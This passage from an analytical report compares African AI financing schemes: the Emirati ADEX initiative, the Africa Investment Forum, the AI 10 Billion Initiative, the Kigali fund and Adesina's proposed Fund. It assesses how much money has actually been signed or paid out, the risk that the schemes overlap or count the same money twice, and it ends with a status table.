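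The managers call the platform "African co-owned", but the article names no African shareholder and describes no voting rule. Emirati technology companies are to work with African ministries and telephone companies in special zones for education and farming. For 2026, the managers planned to agree on project lists with African governments, find other investors and begin designing the first zones.

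Global Trade Alert's *ADEX announces USD 1 billion in financing* (2025), an entry from a trade policy monitor, classifies the scheme as an export incentive for Emirati firms and as harmful to trade. Tied finance can still be a good deal for an African buyer if the product is good and the loan is cheap. But a Kenyan start-up with a better tutoring system could lose a contract because its Emirati competitor offers a loan. The scheme would then work against Adesina's hope that Africans will build AI and own the intellectual property.

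ADEX's spending to date is unknown. On 18 November 2026, a year after the announcement, it held an event in Abu Dhabi to present the initiative and discuss ways to finance projects. In *أبوظبي تستعرض مبادرة بمليار دولار لدعم الذكاء الاصطناعي في إفريقيا*, a report for CNN's Arabic business site, حماد (2026) wrote that the initiative aims to support AI in developing countries, particularly in Africa, so some of the $1 billion may be spent outside the continent. The five target sectors are education, farming, energy and the environment, health care, and digital infrastructure. No available report from the event or before it identifies a signed project or a payment.

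ADEX has publicised payments under another scheme. In May 2025 it agreed to provide 1 billion dirhams ($272 million) to UAE exporters and manufacturers, according to Emirates Development Bank's *ADEX–EDB Partnership to Unlock AED 1 Billion in Export Financing* (2025). Less than 11 months later, its partner had drawn the first 367 million dirhams (about $100 million), according to the bank's *EDB and ADEX Partner to Strengthen Export Financing for UAE Manufacturers* (2026). If ADEX had paid out a similar sum for African AI, it would probably have said so at an event about the initiative.

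The comparison is somewhat unfair. The manufacturing scheme joined two Emirati state institutions that already had customers, whereas an African project might need a ministry's approval, a procurement contract and a parliamentary vote on the debt. Loan contracts can also be confidential, so ADEX may have made small payments without announcing them.

### Investor interest and closed deals

As president of the African Development Bank, Adesina created a much larger experiment in attracting investors, the Africa Investment Forum, which first met in Johannesburg in 2018. Like the Global Africa Investment Summit he now chairs, the Forum introduces investors to projects. Governments and companies present their plans in closed sessions called boardrooms, and the bank adds up the amounts investors express interest in investing.

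The bank reported $38.7 billion of interest in 49 deals in 2018 and $40.1 billion in 52 deals in 2019. The combined $78.8 billion, from two three-day meetings, is well over the $50 billion that Adesina now wants to mobilise in ten years.

These sums belong before the third step because an investor who expresses interest has not yet signed anything. Two Ghanaian agreements from the 2019 meeting had very different outcomes. The state cocoa board signed a $600 million loan with a group of lenders that included the African Development Bank. The government also signed an agreement for the Skytrain, a $2.6 billion elevated railway in Accra, but it has not been built.

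Two deals are too few to establish the Forum's success rate, and no available report gives a total for deals that closed. Some of the other deals will have gone ahead, perhaps slowly, since a large power station or port can easily take five years to finance. Some investors would have backed their projects without the Forum, so its contribution is hard to measure even when a deal closed.

The amount of interest Adesina needs depends on the closing rate, the share of investor interest that becomes signed investment. If one dollar in ten of the interest from 2018 and 2019 was signed, the two meetings produced $7.9 billion. At that illustrative rate, he would need $400 billion of interest to obtain $40 billion from outside investors. At one dollar in two, he would need $80 billion. Readers could therefore learn very little from a future announcement that investors are "interested" in $50 billion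 of African technology until somebody published the signed amounts.

### Whether Adesina's Fund would duplicate the others

Adesina's Fund looks most like the AI 10 Billion Initiative, but the two could do different jobs. The bank and UNDP plan to study countries, prepare projects and introduce investors, but they have not described a large pool of their own cash. Adesina proposes such a pool but has not described how he would find projects. Both would benefit if the Fund invested in projects that the initiative had prepared.

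Without such an agreement, they would compete, especially for money that can absorb the first losses. A European aid ministry with $50 million for African AI is unlikely to give it to both. They would also ask the same African finance ministries for support and pursue the same few projects that already have electricity and customers. If each hired its own team to assess Rwanda's data centres, Rwandan officials would answer the same questions twice.

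The Fund would overlap less with the initiative if it funded work outside the initiative's plan, such as robotics laboratories, chip design or university posts. These earn little, so Adesina would find it harder to attract investors to them.

The Kigali fund has a similar purpose to Adesina's, but so little of it is in place that there is hardly anything to duplicate yet. It has the endorsement of 52 governments, which Adesina lacks. He could offer his Fund as the first $10 billion of the $60 billion, which would give the signatories an experienced fundraiser and give him a political mandate. He would also have to deal with the unresolved arguments about governance. The Emirati scheme is more likely to be a rival because ADEX exists to promote Emirati companies, though it could lend alongside the Fund when one of those companies wins a contract.

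Smaller plans are multiplying too. Morocco plans to create a start-up fund of 2.5 billion dirhams ($256 million) to help develop AI at home instead of importing it (Whitehead, *Morocco Plans $256m Fund for AI Startups*, 2026). In South Africa, President Cyril Ramaphosa has backed entrepreneurs who want to set up a venture capital fund of 100 million rand, roughly $6 million (Whitehead, *Ramaphosa Backs Planned R100m AI Startup Fund After Silicon Valley Visit*, 2026). The East African Community has also agreed to establish a regional AI fund. National fund managers know their local founders and can move faster, so a continental fund may do better to invest through national funds than to open an office in every capital.

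Having so many schemes makes it easy to count the same money several times. Suppose the African Development Bank lends $50 million to a data centre in Kigali. The bank could count the loan towards AI 10 Billion, the signatories could count it towards their $60 billion, and Adesina could count it towards his $50 billion if the Fund had bought a small stake. Together, the three totals would rise by $150 million for a single $50 million loan. A shared public register that listed each payment once would prevent this at almost no cost compared with the sums involved.

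### How far each scheme has got

"None found" in the table means the available reports mention no such money, though the true figure could be above zero. For the Kigali fund, it is very likely zero, since the fund has no known account to pay from. The Africa Investment Forum is a marketplace, not a fund, so its row shows investor interest instead of a target.

| Scheme | Target | Signed money | Disbursement | Status in early December 2026 |
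|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kigali fund, April 2025 | $60 billion, no deadline | None found | None found | Endorsed by 52 countries; no known legal vehicle or manager |
| UAE initiative, November 2025 | $1 billion | None found; anchor capital "projected" | None found; small or confidential loans possible | Run by an existing export office, which is still presenting it to partners |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative, February 2026 | Up to $10 billion by 2035 | None found | None found for projects; some preparation costs likely | Starting work in five unnamed countries |
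| Africa Investment Forum, 2018 and 2019 meetings | $78.8 billion of investor interest | At least $600 million, for Ghana's cocoa board; full total not found | Total not found | Some deals signed; the Accra Skytrain unbuilt |
| Adesina's Fund, November 2026 | $10 billion, to anchor $50 billion | None found | None found | Proposed; no host or investors named |
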